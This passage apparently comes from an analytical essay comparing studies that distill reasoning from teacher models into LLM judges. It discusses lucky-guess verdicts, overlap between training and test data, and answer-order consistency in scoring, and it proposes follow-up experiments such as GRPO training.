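It may matter more whether a judgment demonstrates something the student can reuse. A judgment that works through a clinical formula helps with every later patient who needs that formula, but an explanation of a single exam question may not help with the next. The comparison of effort levels for gpt-oss-120b comes closest to testing teacher quality, but the length of the student's own reasoning changed too. Nobody has yet repeated the Salesforce experiment with a stronger teacher in place of Llama.

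**The source of the labels** affects how much bad reasoning reaches the student. Some of a teacher's verdicts match independent labels by luck, but this can't happen when the teacher's own opinion is the standard, as in the Meta and Yale study. By the earlier calculation, lucky guesses make up about 12% of Opus 4.6's correct verdicts in the medical study, compared with 81% for J4R's teacher on ReasoningJudgeBench.

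J4R's data selection probably made this worse. Xu and colleagues could easily test this by putting back the teacher's reasoning for the pairs it always judged correctly, then training a second student.

**The distance between training and test data** was small for the medical judge and the Meta and Yale judges, which gave them an advantage: their tests came from the same sources as their training data. This can't explain every improvement, because RM-R1 improved on public benchmarks it had not trained on, and the judges that Singh and colleagues distilled improved on new questions. Whether the medical judge would also be better at a sixth medical task is untested.

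Differences in scoring could also explain some of the disagreement. J4R counted a judgment as correct only if the judge gave the right verdict with the two answers shown in both orders. The medical study showed each pair in one random order, and the main Meta and Yale judges scored one answer at a time, so these studies would not have detected a loss of consistency between orders. Sage would have detected it, and the distilled judges it tested became more consistent, but they too had started from general chat models.

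Another useful test would be to train the Salesforce SFT judge further with GRPO. Reinforcement learning that compares both answer orders might repair most of the damage. The result would also show whether a second round of distillation helps later reinforcement learning, even when it lowers the judge's score at first.
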